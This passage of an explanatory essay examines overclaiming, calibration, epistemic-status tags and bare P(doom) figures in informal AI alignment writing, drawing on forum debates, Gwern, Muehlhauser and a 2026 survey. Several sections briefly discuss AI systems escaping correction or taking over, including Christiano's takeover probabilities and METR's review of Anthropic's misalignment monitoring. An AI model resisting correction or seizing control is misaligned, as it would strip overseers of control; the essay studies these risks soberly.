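# Overclaiming and Confidence Signals in Informal AI Alignment Writing

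## What counts as overclaiming

Overclaiming means stating a conclusion more strongly or more broadly than its support warrants. AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence pursue aims that people intend and benefit from. Researchers in the field mainly worry that a system more capable than its makers could pursue other aims, and that its makers could no longer correct it. They disagree about how likely this is and what would prevent it. Much of that disagreement takes place on public forums and personal blogs, where posts need no peer review before publication, so readers have to judge from the text whether the author's confidence is justified.

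### Forum posts and papers

Alignment researchers turned to forums partly because universities had little interest in their work. The field grew out of the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000 and later the discussion site LessWrong. In Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger recalls that most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. The literature review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) dates the start of serious publishing on its subject to about 2015. In 2018, the LessWrong team opened the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot that Habryka (2018) presented in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* as a hub for technical research and discussion. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* lists web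 forums among the core sites where the community produces knowledge, alongside forecasting, research and prize competitions.

Researchers kept publishing informally after academic interest grew because it was faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish. In 2023, Krueger asked researchers outside academia why they avoided the usual venues and heard less flattering reasons. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write a machine learning paper, and were busy.

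*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) gathered the field's writing up to 2022 and found 2,138 posts on the Alignment Forum and 707 alignment preprints. The gap was probably smaller, because the collection of preprints was less complete after 2019. When the researchers trained a classifier to find the missing ones, they found that preprints were growing about as fast as posts. The more useful finding here is that theoretical work (the conceptual foundations of alignment, human values, governance) tended to go to the forum, while applied work on training agents and language models tended to go to the preprint server. These data predate ChatGPT, so the balance may have changed since.

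A paper is a research article, including a preprint, written to the conventions of a conference or journal. Its author usually expects strangers to referee it, and usually reports an experiment or a proof they can inspect. Authors publish forum posts when they decide the posts are ready. A forum post tends to be shorter, is written for people who have read the earlier posts, and often relies on conceptual arguments, for instance about the goals a very capable system would have. Any review happens after posting, through comments and votes.

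Informal posts do sometimes get feedback. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua quickly posted an idea about overconfident AI systems, wrote of being "fairly confident in the core claims", and drew far more discussion than expected. Twenty votes on whether readers agreed gave a net score of −2. Hua thanked the commenters and planned a longer post, whose title left open whether the original view would hold up. The organisers of the Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed venue that began inviting submissions in 2026, call forum feedback in general "extremely uneven and illegible", and say that all but the most popular work often lacks deep expert review. They have a reason to think so, since they are setting up an alternative, but they also criticise machine learning conferences, describing the reviewers as rushed and weakly motivated.

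### Credence, calibration, hedges and boosters

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, given as a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of somebody who is 80% confident that a possibility holds and so has a credence of 0.8 in it. Someone who writes "I put 80% on this training method failing" is stating a credence. P(doom) is the informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

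Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often claims given those probabilities turn out true. A forecaster who says "70%" a hundred times and is right seventy times is well calibrated at that level. If an author makes ten claims with 90% confidence in each, about one should turn out false.

An author who is perfectly calibrated at 90% confidence gets nine out of ten claims right only on average. If the claims are independent, the chance of getting exactly nine right is 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 39%. The chance of getting all ten right is 35%, eight 19%, and seven or fewer 7%. A score of eight out of ten is therefore no reason to accuse an author of overclaiming, and a single failed prediction is almost no evidence about calibration. Alignment claims are even harder to test because they are seldom independent. Ten predictions about the first superhuman system may all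 depend on one assumption about how developers will train it, in which case they provide little more information than one prediction would.

Measuring calibration also requires deciding which claims count as "such claims". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011), heads on the first toss of a coin is relevantly similar to heads on the second, but not to a six on a die. Philosophers who use calibration in their arguments do not claim that one correct grouping always exists. For "the first superintelligent system will resist being switched off", it is hard to say which other claims belong in the group, let alone how often they came true.

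Most sentences in a post include no number, so readers judge the author's confidence by the wording. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "suggest" and "may" in "These results suggest that the model may conceal its goals." A booster strengthens a claim, as "clearly prove" does in "These results clearly prove that the model conceals its goals." Neither is a fault in itself, and if the results do prove the claim, the second sentence is better. Forum authors often add an epistemic-status tag, a short note on how sure they are or what the post is based on.

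### Too confident, or too broad

A claim can be stated with more confidence than its evidence supports, as when a writer says "certainly" but the evidence only supports "probably". It can also be too broad in scope, as when a writer makes a claim about "all AI systems" using evidence from one language model. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool that scores overstatement in machine learning papers, likewise assesses the "strength and scope" of each claim.

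A claim about many systems is a conjunction of claims about each one, so it can't be more probable than any of them. Suppose an author has good grounds for 95% credence that a safety method will fail on each of ten kinds of system. If the ten cases are independent, the credence that it fails on all ten should be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. An author who still writes "95%" for all ten has overclaimed, even without adding a booster such as "clearly". If the failures share a cause, the right figure could stay close to 95%, but the author then has to argue for that shared cause.

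A modestly worded claim can still be too broad. An author on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, relied on "Simulators", an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus about how to understand language models. The essay was nearly two years old, the author wrote, and "I have yet to see anyone disagree with it". Another user, violet hour, pointed to critical comments under the essay, including one that called its core thesis wrong, and to critical posts by Beth Barnes and Ryan Greenblatt. The original remark may well have been literally true, since it described only what its author had seen, but treating the framework as uncontroversial on that basis went much too far.

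### Stronger than what?

The phrase "more than the support warrants" doesn't specify which support counts. People use three standards, and those who accuse each other of overclaiming often have different ones in mind.

- **Shown evidence:** the claim is stronger than the evidence on the page.
- **Held evidence:** the claim is stronger than the evidence the author has, published or not.
- **Outcome:** the claim is stronger than the truth turned out to warrant.

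James and colleagues judge overclaiming by the evidence a paper shows, comparing the claims in its abstract and introduction with the methods and results in the rest of the paper. They observe that overstated claims are rarely outright false. Any reader can apply this standard on the day of publication. It fits forum posts less neatly, because the support for a post is often spread over years of earlier posts. A fair reader should count an argument that the author links to. Even so, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that when answering their critics in AI safety they can find "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that the community shares.

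Outsiders can seldom check whether a claim matches the evidence its author held, because that depends on the author's own reasoning. Judging a claim by its outcome requires waiting. That standard is also lopsided for predictions of human extinction, since nobody would be left to record that the pessimists had been right.

These standards can lead to very different judgments, as a thought experiment shows. Ruth and Omar each publish a post giving a 90% chance that a certain safety method will fail on the next generation of models. Ruth reports that the method failed on eighteen of the twenty recent models she tested, and explains why she expects the next generation to resemble them. Omar has run twenty tests of the same quality and seen the same eighteen failures, but his employer won't let him publish the results, so he gives only the 90% prediction.

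If we judge Omar and Ruth by the evidence they show, Omar overclaims and Ruth does not. If we judge them by the evidence they have, neither overclaims, since both have good grounds for 90%. If we judge them by the outcome, either both overclaim or neither does, because they said the same thing about the same event.

Omar can reply that "I am 90% confident" accurately describes his state of mind. That is fair, and nobody should accuse him of believing the wrong thing. But people mostly publish predictions so that others will adopt them, and a reader who adopts Omar's 90% has only his word for it and can't tell whether he made the number up. His word might be enough if he had a long public record of well-calibrated forecasts, and a link to that record would count as evidence.

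Showing the steps behind a claim protects readers only if the author includes the steps that matter. If Ruth had also run thirty equally relevant tests in which the method worked, and left them out, her post would read the same, and a reader who checked it against the evidence shown would still accept it. But the method would have failed in only eighteen of her fifty tests, or 36%, so her figure of 90% would be a gross overclaim.

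### When a confident claim proves false

If the method works on the next generation after all, the claim to which the honest Ruth gave 90% was false, but it does not follow that she overclaimed. Her evidence supported 90%, which leaves a one in ten chance of this result, and an author who was never wrong about such claims would be stating credences that were too low. Under the outcome standard, applied claim by claim, any credence above zero in a false claim is an overclaim. Only a person who gave probability 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood could be sure of meeting that standard. No author has such credences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the omniscient credence function.

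The distinction matters in arguments about doom, where pessimists often say they would be relieved to be wrong. violet hour points out that this can mean two things. Pessimists would presumably be glad if the catastrophe didn't happen but their forecast had still been reasonable when they made it. It is less clear that they would welcome proof that the forecast had been unreasonable from the start, which is the only one of the two outcomes that would show an overclaim.

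An author who guesses that a method will fail, writes "certainly", and turns out to be right has still overclaimed, whether judged by the evidence shown or the evidence held. Outcomes can still expose a pattern of overclaiming across many claims. If only six in ten of an author's 90% claims come true over several hundred varied cases, the 90% was too high, however good each argument looked when it appeared. Few alignment writers have nearly that many resolved claims, so a reader with only one post has to rely mostly on the evidence it shows.

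### Underclaiming

An author could avoid nearly all of these charges by hedging every sentence heavily, but that would lead to the opposite fault, underclaiming, which means stating a conclusion more weakly or more narrowly than the support warrants. The term comes from *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021), which used it in a narrower sense, for scholarly claims that make the best language systems look less capable than they are.

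One of Bowman's cases starts with a 2017 experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang altered the passages in a reading-comprehension test in ways that did not fool people. The best system they studied scored 81 on the original test and 39 on the harder of two altered versions. By 2019, a newer model scored 69 on that version. Yet an award-winning 2020 paper cited the 2017 result to support a claim about how "current deep learning systems" behave. The experiment was sound, but the paper applied its result to systems that Jia and Liang had never tested.

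That statement was a flat, general claim that underclaimed what the systems could do by overclaiming how badly they failed. The same thing can happen in alignment writing. "No existing safety method works" sounds cautious because it warns people about danger, but it is a claim about every existing method and needs equally broad evidence. A sentence's worried or relaxed tone is a poor guide to whether it overclaims.

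Bowman argues that playing down capabilities causes practical problems. A company that can see its system working will stop listening to researchers who insist that it doesn't, and may then ignore them when they are right about the harm it does. Society also prepares badly for capabilities that experts have played down. Understating a risk does similar damage. An author who has good grounds for putting a risk at 90% but writes "it is conceivable that" leaves readers far less prepared than the evidence justifies.

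The calibration measures in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy penalise overconfidence and underconfidence alike, according to how far a credence is from the frequency of true claims. Someone who says 90% about claims that come true 60% of the time is off by 30 percentage points, as is someone who says 60% about claims that come true 90% of the time. The editors of the Alignment Journal apply a similar standard to prose by requiring authors to give caveats a "prominence appropriate to their seriousness", which rules out putting a serious caveat in an appendix or a trivial one in the abstract.

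## Epistemic-status tags

Forum authors put epistemic-status tags above the first sentence of a post, the most prominent place for a caveat. A tag can be two words long ("pretty confident") or a full paragraph on the author's qualifications, the hours they spent and the people who read a draft. *Epistemic status* (2022), an EA Forum explainer, uses Urban Dictionary's definition of the tag as a short disclaimer about how confident the author is, how much reputation they would stake on the post, and what tests its thesis has passed. These three don't always match, since an author may feel sure of an idea that nobody has tested, or refuse to stake any reputation on one that has passed several tests.

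### Where the tag came from

The fullest history of the tag is a comment by the LessWrong user quanticle on Raemon's *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status* (2018). According to quanticle, the blogger muflax invented a small set of belief labels, the essayist Gwern turned them into a fixed scale, and Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, loosened the scale into free text that everybody else then copied. Descriptions by muflax and Gwern themselves support most, but not all, of this account.

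muflax (2011), in *Epistemic State*, had a more modest aim than quanticle supposes. quanticle thinks the original purpose was to give people a standard set of words, so that they could compare their confidence and reach agreement sooner. muflax's problem was old texts. He had changed his mind about some of them and didn't want to throw them away, but he worried that readers would think he still endorsed them. The labels recorded whether he still believed a text, believed part of it, or never had. He wrote nothing there about comparing his confidence with anybody else's. quanticle also gives "strongly believed" as one of the labels. *Epistemic State* doesn't include it, but it doesn't include the definition of "log" that Gwern took over from muflax either, so muflax probably set out the full list somewhere else.

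Gwern certainly got the idea from muflax, and admits in *About This Website* to having stolen it. Gwern kept muflax's labels for writing that makes no real claims, such as "log" for collections of data and "fiction" for stories, and replaced the others with eight words for subjective probability: certain, highly likely, likely, possible, unlikely, highly unlikely, remote and impossible. Most of these come from the Kesselman List of Estimative Words, which quanticle links to the vocabulary of American intelligence analysts. Issa Rice later adopted the same eight words for a personal website, and Rice's page *Belief* gives the same history.

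Gwern uses the label to express how well supported an essay is, or how likely its ideas are to be right, and these can differ. Omar, the imaginary author whose employer wouldn't let him publish his test results, could honestly label his prediction "highly likely" to be right. He would need a much weaker word to describe how well supported it is, since his post contains no support.

The evidence that the tag passed from Gwern to Alexander is thinner. quanticle asserts that it did, and others at least associate the tag with Alexander. In the same discussion, Gordon Seidoh Worley disliked tags partly because using one felt like copying Alexander. Chris Krycho, in *Epistemic Status*, credits LessWrong, Alexander's Slate Star Codex and Sarah Constantin's blog. As far as quanticle could tell, Alexander used the free text mainly as a disclaimer on wildly speculative posts.

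By the end of 2016, Raemon was pleased to report in the LessWrong post *Epistemic Effort* that the tag had "hit a critical mass of adoption". In 2022, the EA Forum explainer called it common. Neither gave a figure, and there seems to be no count of posts that carry a tag. Researchers could start by searching the text of the 2,138 Alignment Forum posts that Kirchner and colleagues collected.

### What authors report in a tag

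Authors can report almost anything in free text, and many report a credence, usually in words. One author in the EA Forum explainer's collection was "Pretty confident", though with "enthusiasm on the verge of partisanship". Hua, writing about overconfident AI systems, was similarly "fairly confident in the core claims". Readers learn little from such statements unless they know the author's record.

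Other authors give their reasons and let readers set their own credence. A post about information-security consulting opened by disclosing that its author had worked for one year in a junior role and had seen five projects, each for a different client. This is more useful to a stranger than "fairly confident", because anyone can judge how much five projects can show. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk, once doubted that anybody could clearly build an advanced AI agent that avoids a certain class of problems. *Reasoning Transparency* (Muehlhauser, 2017) reproduces the footnote in which Open Philanthropy disclosed that its grounds were reading and "many informal conversations". Readers can't check those conversations, but they know that the claim doesn't rest on a proof.

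Third, writers can report how much effort they put in. An EA Forum author reported spending about 40 hours on a post. Luke Muehlhauser told readers that he did no literature search for a report on when high-level machine intelligence might arrive, having followed that small field since 2011.

Tags about originality are rarer. Alexander once described a post as "pretty good, but I make no claim this is original". Such a tag affects how much a reader should learn from the post. The EA Forum explainer describes three people, A, B and C. B believes something only because A does, and C believes it because A and B both do. A and B then notice that C agrees and become more confident, although everything still depends on A's first opinion. Alignment researchers read one another's posts constantly, so an author who writes "I got this argument from A" can keep a reader from counting A's opinion twice.

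Some tags are mainly requests for a certain kind of discussion. One author was "writing off-the-cuff" and "would welcome pushback and feedback". The explainer expects critics to be more generous to such an author than to one who argued flatly for something false. Authors also use tags to narrow the scope of a post ("I'm mainly referring to university group community builders") or to admit a bias ("highly motivated reasoning" in favour of veganism). In 2018, the LessWrong user Pattern tried to list the uses of tags and included legal disclaimers and warnings about heavy mathematics, which have nothing to do with confidence.

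Some tags are jokes. One in the explainer's collection reads, in full, "Divine revelation". A LessWrong post, *Epistemic status: poetry*, consists of parody tags, including a longer version of the same joke in which the voices of the gods have tattooed the ideas into the author's mind. Another tag in the post is about AI doom, or something close to it. It describes the state of mind of someone first realising that they are allowed to be wrong, even when a much smarter person has an argument they can't refute that includes the words "literally the end of the world". This is one of the better descriptions of how an outsider may feel in an argument about alignment, but it is useless as a report of the author's confidence.

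Most of the serious tags in the explainer's collection express a lot of uncertainty, and its author would like to see more posts "lean into their beliefs" when those beliefs are real. Habitually opening with modesty can also lead writers to underclaim.

### The 2018 debate over a dedicated field

Raemon, who worked on the LessWrong site, wanted it to have a deserved reputation for sound thinking and also to leave room for playful, early-stage ideas. The proposal was to make the tag an official field in the form for submitting posts. Authors would pick one of four options and could add free text:

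- **Empty**, for old posts and posts that don't fit.
- **Exploratory**, for brainstorming, which critics should treat in the same spirit.
- **My Best Guess**, for an idea the author is pretty sure is good and wants seriously criticised.
- **Authoritative**, for a strong claim that the author is confident has "legible evidence" behind it.

Raemon tagged the proposal itself "My best guess" and described the effort behind it as talking to two or three people who liked it.

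quanticle supported the field on condition that the list was fixed. Authors had turned free text into "a bonus field" for showing "how witty and subversive they are", and quanticle had mostly stopped reading it. Fixed categories would let readers compare posts and let the software filter them. Raemon agreed that witty tags were on the rise, and noted that they are only funny while most posts don't have them, but thought a single closed list would cost too much. quanticle then offered a compromise: choosing a fixed status would unlock a text box of about 140 characters. Oliver Habryka, who also worked on the site, replied that the team had roughly that in mind.

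Vladimir Nesov objected that a closed list would be like a multiple-choice test in which every answer is slightly wrong. quanticle answered that losing nuance hurts the writer but helps the reader. I think quanticle is only partly right.

A shared word helps readers only if writers mean the same thing by it, and they may not. A commenter under *Epistemic Effort* recalled that intelligence analysts had taken great care over words such as "possibly" and "likely", but gave very different probabilities when asked what the words meant. Gwern's eight words, which quanticle would have preferred to Raemon's four options, also come from intelligence analysis. *About This Website* attaches no numbers to them.

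Raemon's options have a different weakness in that they mix confidence with evidence. An author who is 95% sure on grounds that readers can't inspect is too sure for "Exploratory" and can't honestly choose "Authoritative", so they are left with "My Best Guess", the same label that an author who is 65% sure would use. The user ESRogs asked whether Raemon had tried the labels on a sample of existing posts, and Raemon had not. Two people could have labelled the same fifty posts independently and seen how often they agreed.

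Adam Zerner defended free-text tags, arguing that readers can pick up what they imply. To Zerner, the word "Casual" alone implied that the author had done little research and was neither very confident nor very sceptical. Said Achmiz replied that picking up such implications takes a great deal of shared culture, more than Achmiz often had even after years of reading the site, and that illegible tags suit a community that wants to be insular. Slider, another user in the thread, gave this worry some support. After seeing the tags in random posts, Slider had concluded, "I don't know what these people are doing, so I can't really participate."

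Worley rejected tags altogether, saying authors should "just be a better writer" and deal with their doubts in the body of the text. Raemon cited Sarah Constantin, who had written a post in a more confident tone than she felt. When readers complained, she explained that she found it harder to think while checking whether each sentence sounded modest enough. A tag would let such an author write plainly and state her doubts separately. Worley, by contrast, worked out what a belief was by looking for words that fit its strength.

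Both describe what helps a particular person write, and both may be accurate, but they don't settle what helps the reader. Worley's method has one clear advantage for the reader, because a doubt stated inside a sentence stays with it when someone quotes the sentence elsewhere.

Epistemic-status tags remained free text after the debate. Two surveys of alignment research, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* and *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape*, link to Raemon's proposal. The idea of a dedicated field returned later as a proposed "Limitations" field for forum posts.

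### Effort, and permission to publish

*Epistemic Effort* had already suggested a different approach, in which authors report the steps they took to check an idea instead of how confident they feel. Raemon's examples start with having "thought about it musingly" and five minutes of serious thought by a timer, then move through talking to people the author respects, building a model that makes predictions and reviewing the literature, and end with a randomised controlled trial. The post's own tag reported five minutes of serious thought, 45 minutes of writing and more than 80% confidence that the idea was worth trying.

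A calculation with made-up numbers shows why effort is informative. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that a post has a serious flaw. Five minutes of looking would expose such a flaw one time in five, and a literature review four times in five. If the author found nothing, the chance of a flaw falls from 50% to only 44% after five minutes of looking, but to 17% after a literature review.

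The best objection to effort tags is that these detection rates depend on who is looking. One commenter expected the economist Robin Hanson to do better with five minutes of thought about economics than an average undergraduate would with a five-hour project. Raemon replied that readers who know Hanson can weigh his five minutes accordingly. That is true, but it again relies on shared background that newcomers lack.

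Another commenter pointed out that effort is different from testing, since people can work hard on "flights of fancy". The commenter proposed that authors report how hard their idea would be to falsify, on a scale from "trivial" to "never". Many alignment claims concern systems more capable than any that exist, so they would fall near the "never" end, under "potentially possible". An author could spend a hundred hours on such a claim without testing it. Raemon accepted the point and edited the post to stress that the list should lead quickly to empirical tests.

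In *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing* (2018), the software developer and blogger Devon Zuegel admits to having adopted the tags as "a hack in order to publish half-baked ideas". An essay arguing that totalitarian government might make sense at a very small scale, as in Singapore, had sat in a folder for years because Zuegel could argue equally well against it. Zuegel felt free to share both the idea and the doubt with a friend, and then realised that a blog post could include both. Zuegel also came to see that tags let readers follow the steps of an argument and find exactly where they disagreed, and let authors explore an odd idea without tying their identity to it.

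Rice likewise finds belief labels most useful on pages that are interesting but doubtful, and argues that readers gain if the labels lead people to share more valuable ideas. This seems right, but it also means that tags affect which posts get published. If authors use them to release drafts they would otherwise have kept private, the average post becomes less reliable even though each author has become more candid, and readers benefit overall only if they heed the tags.

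### Hard cases

One tag often has to cover many claims. Suppose a post makes nine background claims that each deserve 97% credence and one central claim that deserves 60%. The average is about 93%, so "very confident" describes the post as a whole fairly well but overstates the confidence due to the central claim, which is the main reason people read the post. Gwern's *Manual of Style* specifies a single word for how confident the author is in a page "broadly, overall", though an essay on the site may run to 10,000 words.

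Authors can reduce the problem by naming the claim they mean. Hua did this by referring to "core claims". Zuegel did it better, reporting high confidence about personal experience and "mid-high confidence that it generalizes". The EA Forum explainer recommends separate notes for separate sections of a long post. Its author follows this advice in one place, where they say they are sure that the jargon confuses some newcomers, unsure how much harm that does, and pretty confident that more people should link the phrase to an explanation.

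A modest tag is harder to judge when the text below it is confident. One EA Forum author was "uncertain" but had "removed most weasel words for clarity", and asked readers not to take the post too literally. Gwern's style guide has a similar policy of avoiding hedges "even at the risk of making overly-strong claims" and using the confidence label to express doubt.

An author who gives a post a modest epistemic-status tag can leave hedges out of the text without overclaiming. If the tag reads "about 60% confident" and the text reads "the method will fail", a fair reader can take the sentence to mean "the method will probably fail". But adding a booster, as in "the method will clearly fail", contradicts the tag, because an author who is only 60% confident doesn't find the failure clear.

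The fix for a claim that is too broad is a tag about scope, like the one that limited a post to university groups, because a low credence doesn't narrow the claim.

Tags also get lost when people quote or summarise individual sentences. Even on the site, Chris Leong had started putting such notes after the first paragraph, because at the top they took up the preview meant to attract readers. The explainer tells very uncertain authors to repeat their doubts in the body, which is close to what Worley had wanted.

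The most troubling tags lower the author's accountability without weakening the claim. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of Muehlhauser's essay showed how easily this happens by writing two tags for one comment. The confident version cited several hours of thought, a year of training in logic and 1,500 to 2,000 earlier posts and comments. In the humble version, the commenter was tired, had spent a few minutes on the subject, was no expert and only wanted "to stimulate conversation". The commenter vouched for the confident version but thought neither tag was relevant, because the argument was the same in both cases and readers should attack the argument.

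The commenter goes too far in calling such information irrelevant, because a reader with no time to check an argument has good reason to care whether its author spent hours or minutes on it. But the humble version can be abused. A post might urge every AI company to abandon a line of safety research, under the tag "just some rough thoughts". Its author could then claim foresight if the research fails, and say the thoughts were only rough if it succeeds. Zuegel would call this freedom to explore, which would be fair if the recommendation were also written as an idea to explore. A numerical tag is harder to abuse in this way, because readers can eventually check the author's calibration.

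### Confidence claim by claim

Muehlhauser's essay, written for Open Philanthropy in December 2017, sets out the main alternative to a single tag. He starts from the reader's question, "How should I update my view in response to this?" His three main recommendations are that authors open with a summary whose points link to the supporting sections, indicate which considerations matter most to their conclusions, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what support they have for it.

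He credits papers with many useful practices, including methods sections, open data and preregistration. But he complains that many give little information about "roughly how confident the authors are in different claims", and that some cite whole books without a page number. A specialist can use a methods section to work out how much to believe, but not how confident the authors are, and they usually know their study's weak points better than anyone.

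Muehlhauser thinks the effort put into a claim should depend on how much it matters, and he doesn't ask for a probability on every sentence. His most demanding example is the charity evaluator GiveWell's review of the Against Malaria Foundation, which has 125 endnotes, and he thinks that level of documentation isn't worth the effort for most analysts. In a report on insomnia, he called one therapy "plausibly" the most common in clinical practice. One to three hours of research could have made him surer, but nothing important depended on the claim. Where he claimed a fairly complete list of about 70 systematic reviews, he added a footnote giving 70% confidence that he had missed fewer than five of a kind he defined precisely enough for someone to check.

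He separates the kind of support for a claim from the author's confidence in it. An author may have examined a study closely, skimmed it, relied on an expert they can't assess, or have only "a vague impression" from conversations. He recommends saying which, and gives the example "Supposedly (I haven't checked)" from his own work, a phrase he notes would rarely appear in a scientific paper. Readers who see it know which claim to check before relying on it.

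Writers can be equally candid about how they reached a conclusion. In a report on which animals are conscious, Muehlhauser printed his probabilities next to a table comparing species on four factors. He explained that he had started with intuitive probabilities, then asked himself what seemed to influence them, and filled in the table last. Without that explanation, a reader would naturally assume that he had calculated the probabilities from the factors. He also warned readers not to treat his four main assumptions about consciousness as findings of the investigation, because he had held them before it began.

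An author who works this way avoids the problem with averages, and the doubts are more likely to be quoted with the claims because they sit beside them. Accountability improves less. Muehlhauser guessed that developing a better measure of sleep would cost $2 million to $20 million, then wrote that such figures came from vague memories of conversations and might be off by an order of magnitude. The disclaimer is honest, but it makes the estimate nearly impossible to get wrong. Unlike a vague tag, though, it covers only a few cost estimates, so the author is still answerable for the rest of the report.

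A mathematician commenting on the EA Forum thought the approach fits analytic questions better than worldviews, and doubted that it would help with "What gives life meaning?" or the case for capitalism. Another user, bruce, replied that even on those questions a reader would want to know whether the author had done prize-winning research, surveyed 100 people or was speaking from personal experience. A third commenter added that the approach makes writing take more effort and can discourage exploration, which Zuegel values tags for encouraging.

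One of Muehlhauser's examples is Open Philanthropy's estimate that the chance of transformative AI within twenty years was "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". The first figure is closer to what the organisation believed, and the second is a lower bound that it expected to withstand more criticism. Someone deciding whether the risk deserves any attention could rely on the 1% alone.

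The evaluation group METR drew a similar distinction in its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but it judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

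These two judgments are compatible, as another invented example shows. Suppose that Anthropic's methods would give the answer "low" nine times in ten if the risk were low, and eight times in ten if it were high. A reader who began with 80% credence in low risk should then rise only to about 82% on hearing the answer. Nearly all of the confidence has to come from elsewhere. METR said its own came mainly from the models' limited capabilities rather than from safeguards or alignment training. That reason will weaken as the models improve, which a reader could not have learned from a tag such as "fairly confident that the risk is low". METR also disclosed that examples withheld from the public version had led it to think Anthropic's monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested, so outsiders know the direction of the evidence they can't inspect.

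## Probabilities stated without a derivation

Some authors give only a number, without the tag or the reasons. The best-known example is P(doom). Authors often state it without a derivation, meaning the steps, data or model that the probability follows from and that a reader can check. They often don't define it either.

Scott Alexander collected some of these numbers in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was at 2%, the philosopher Will MacAskill at 3%, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at 10–20%, the forecaster Eli Lifland at 35%, and Yudkowsky apparently above 90%. Alexander noted that Holden Karnofsky's 50% was an answer to "a somewhat related question". The same caveat may apply to others on the list, because people who state a P(doom) define doom differently.

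### What counts as doom

A few weeks later, Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, answered several versions of the question at once, which showed how much the definition matters. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* (Young, 2023) reproduces his answers, in which "powerful AI" means AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Credence | How Christiano divided it |
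|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build, 7% by smarter systems that those systems build |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% through a takeover, 9% in other ways, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% other deaths, 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

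Any of these figures could be quoted as a P(doom), and the largest is more than twice the smallest. Of the 46%, 26 percentage points cover outcomes in which most people are still alive. One reader, who put the chance of an irreversibly ruined future at 80–90%, had assumed that Christiano was closer to 20% than to 50%. After seeing the 46%, the reader realised that the two of them disagreed less than he or she had thought.

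Readers can misinterpret these probabilities even when they have the definitions. The 11% covers only deaths within ten years, while the 22% has no stated deadline, so dividing them to get one half could understate the share of takeovers in which most people die. Christiano told a commenter that nearly all of his takeover probability fell within the ten years, and that his views weren't precise enough to draw the distinction. Another commenter, replying to Young, pointed out that a future can be terrible without being irreversible. A dictator might use AI to rule for a thousand years, after which things could still turn out well.

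The number also depends on what the author assumes people will do about the risk. Christiano's figures allow for the efforts he expects people to make. If nobody tried to avoid it, he thought the chance of a takeover by human-built systems would be more like 50% than 15%, though he doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent scenario.

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, detests the "P(doom)" meme. He would rather people discussed the ideas than whether somebody has the right number, and he complains that a single number mixes up "we might stop" with "it would be safe". Suppose one person thinks that superintelligence, if built, would have a 90% chance of killing everyone, but that there is only a one in three chance that anybody will build it. Another is certain that somebody will build it and thinks it would have a 30% chance of killing everyone. Both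 report a P(doom) of 30%. If talks on an international ban collapse and it becomes certain that somebody will build superintelligence, the first person's P(doom) rises to 90%, while the second's stays at 30%.

### The 2026 survey of AI safety leaders

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" They published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to publication. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine people gave 70% or more, which helps explain why the mean is so far above the median.

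The question doesn't mention AI. Most respondents probably had it in mind, but one thought full extinction would be fairly hard to bring about and expected most of the probability to come from the wider effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The 25% therefore covers every cause, so quoting it as the leaders' credence in an AI catastrophe is inaccurate.

Respondents also disagreed about "disempowerment". One didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence, even if humans no longer existed in their present form. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. If both gave a probability of 25%, they would mean rather different outcomes.

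The sample is narrow, as the organisers acknowledged. Most people who attend a summit on existential risk have already decided that the risk deserves their attention. One critic guessed, also without giving a derivation, that the people invited represented about 30% of the thinking in the field. The survey is useful for learning what this group believes, but it is much weaker evidence of how large the risk is, because the published figures come with at most a short comment and a reader can't tell which of the 59 had good grounds.

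### The objection to bare numbers

Critics of such numbers tend to rely on an argument like this:

1. A probability suggests to readers that its author calculated it.
2. The author shows no calculation.
3. So the number misleads readers about its basis.

Yudkowsky defended a similar argument long before anybody quoted his P(doom). *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (Yudkowsky, 2008) discusses a conference talk about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that some people feared would destroy the world. Physicists had written papers showing that it was safe. The speaker gave at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the papers contained a mistake, and at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the collider would destroy the world if they did. Multiplying these gives at least a one in a million chance of destruction, which is a lot when the whole world is at stake.

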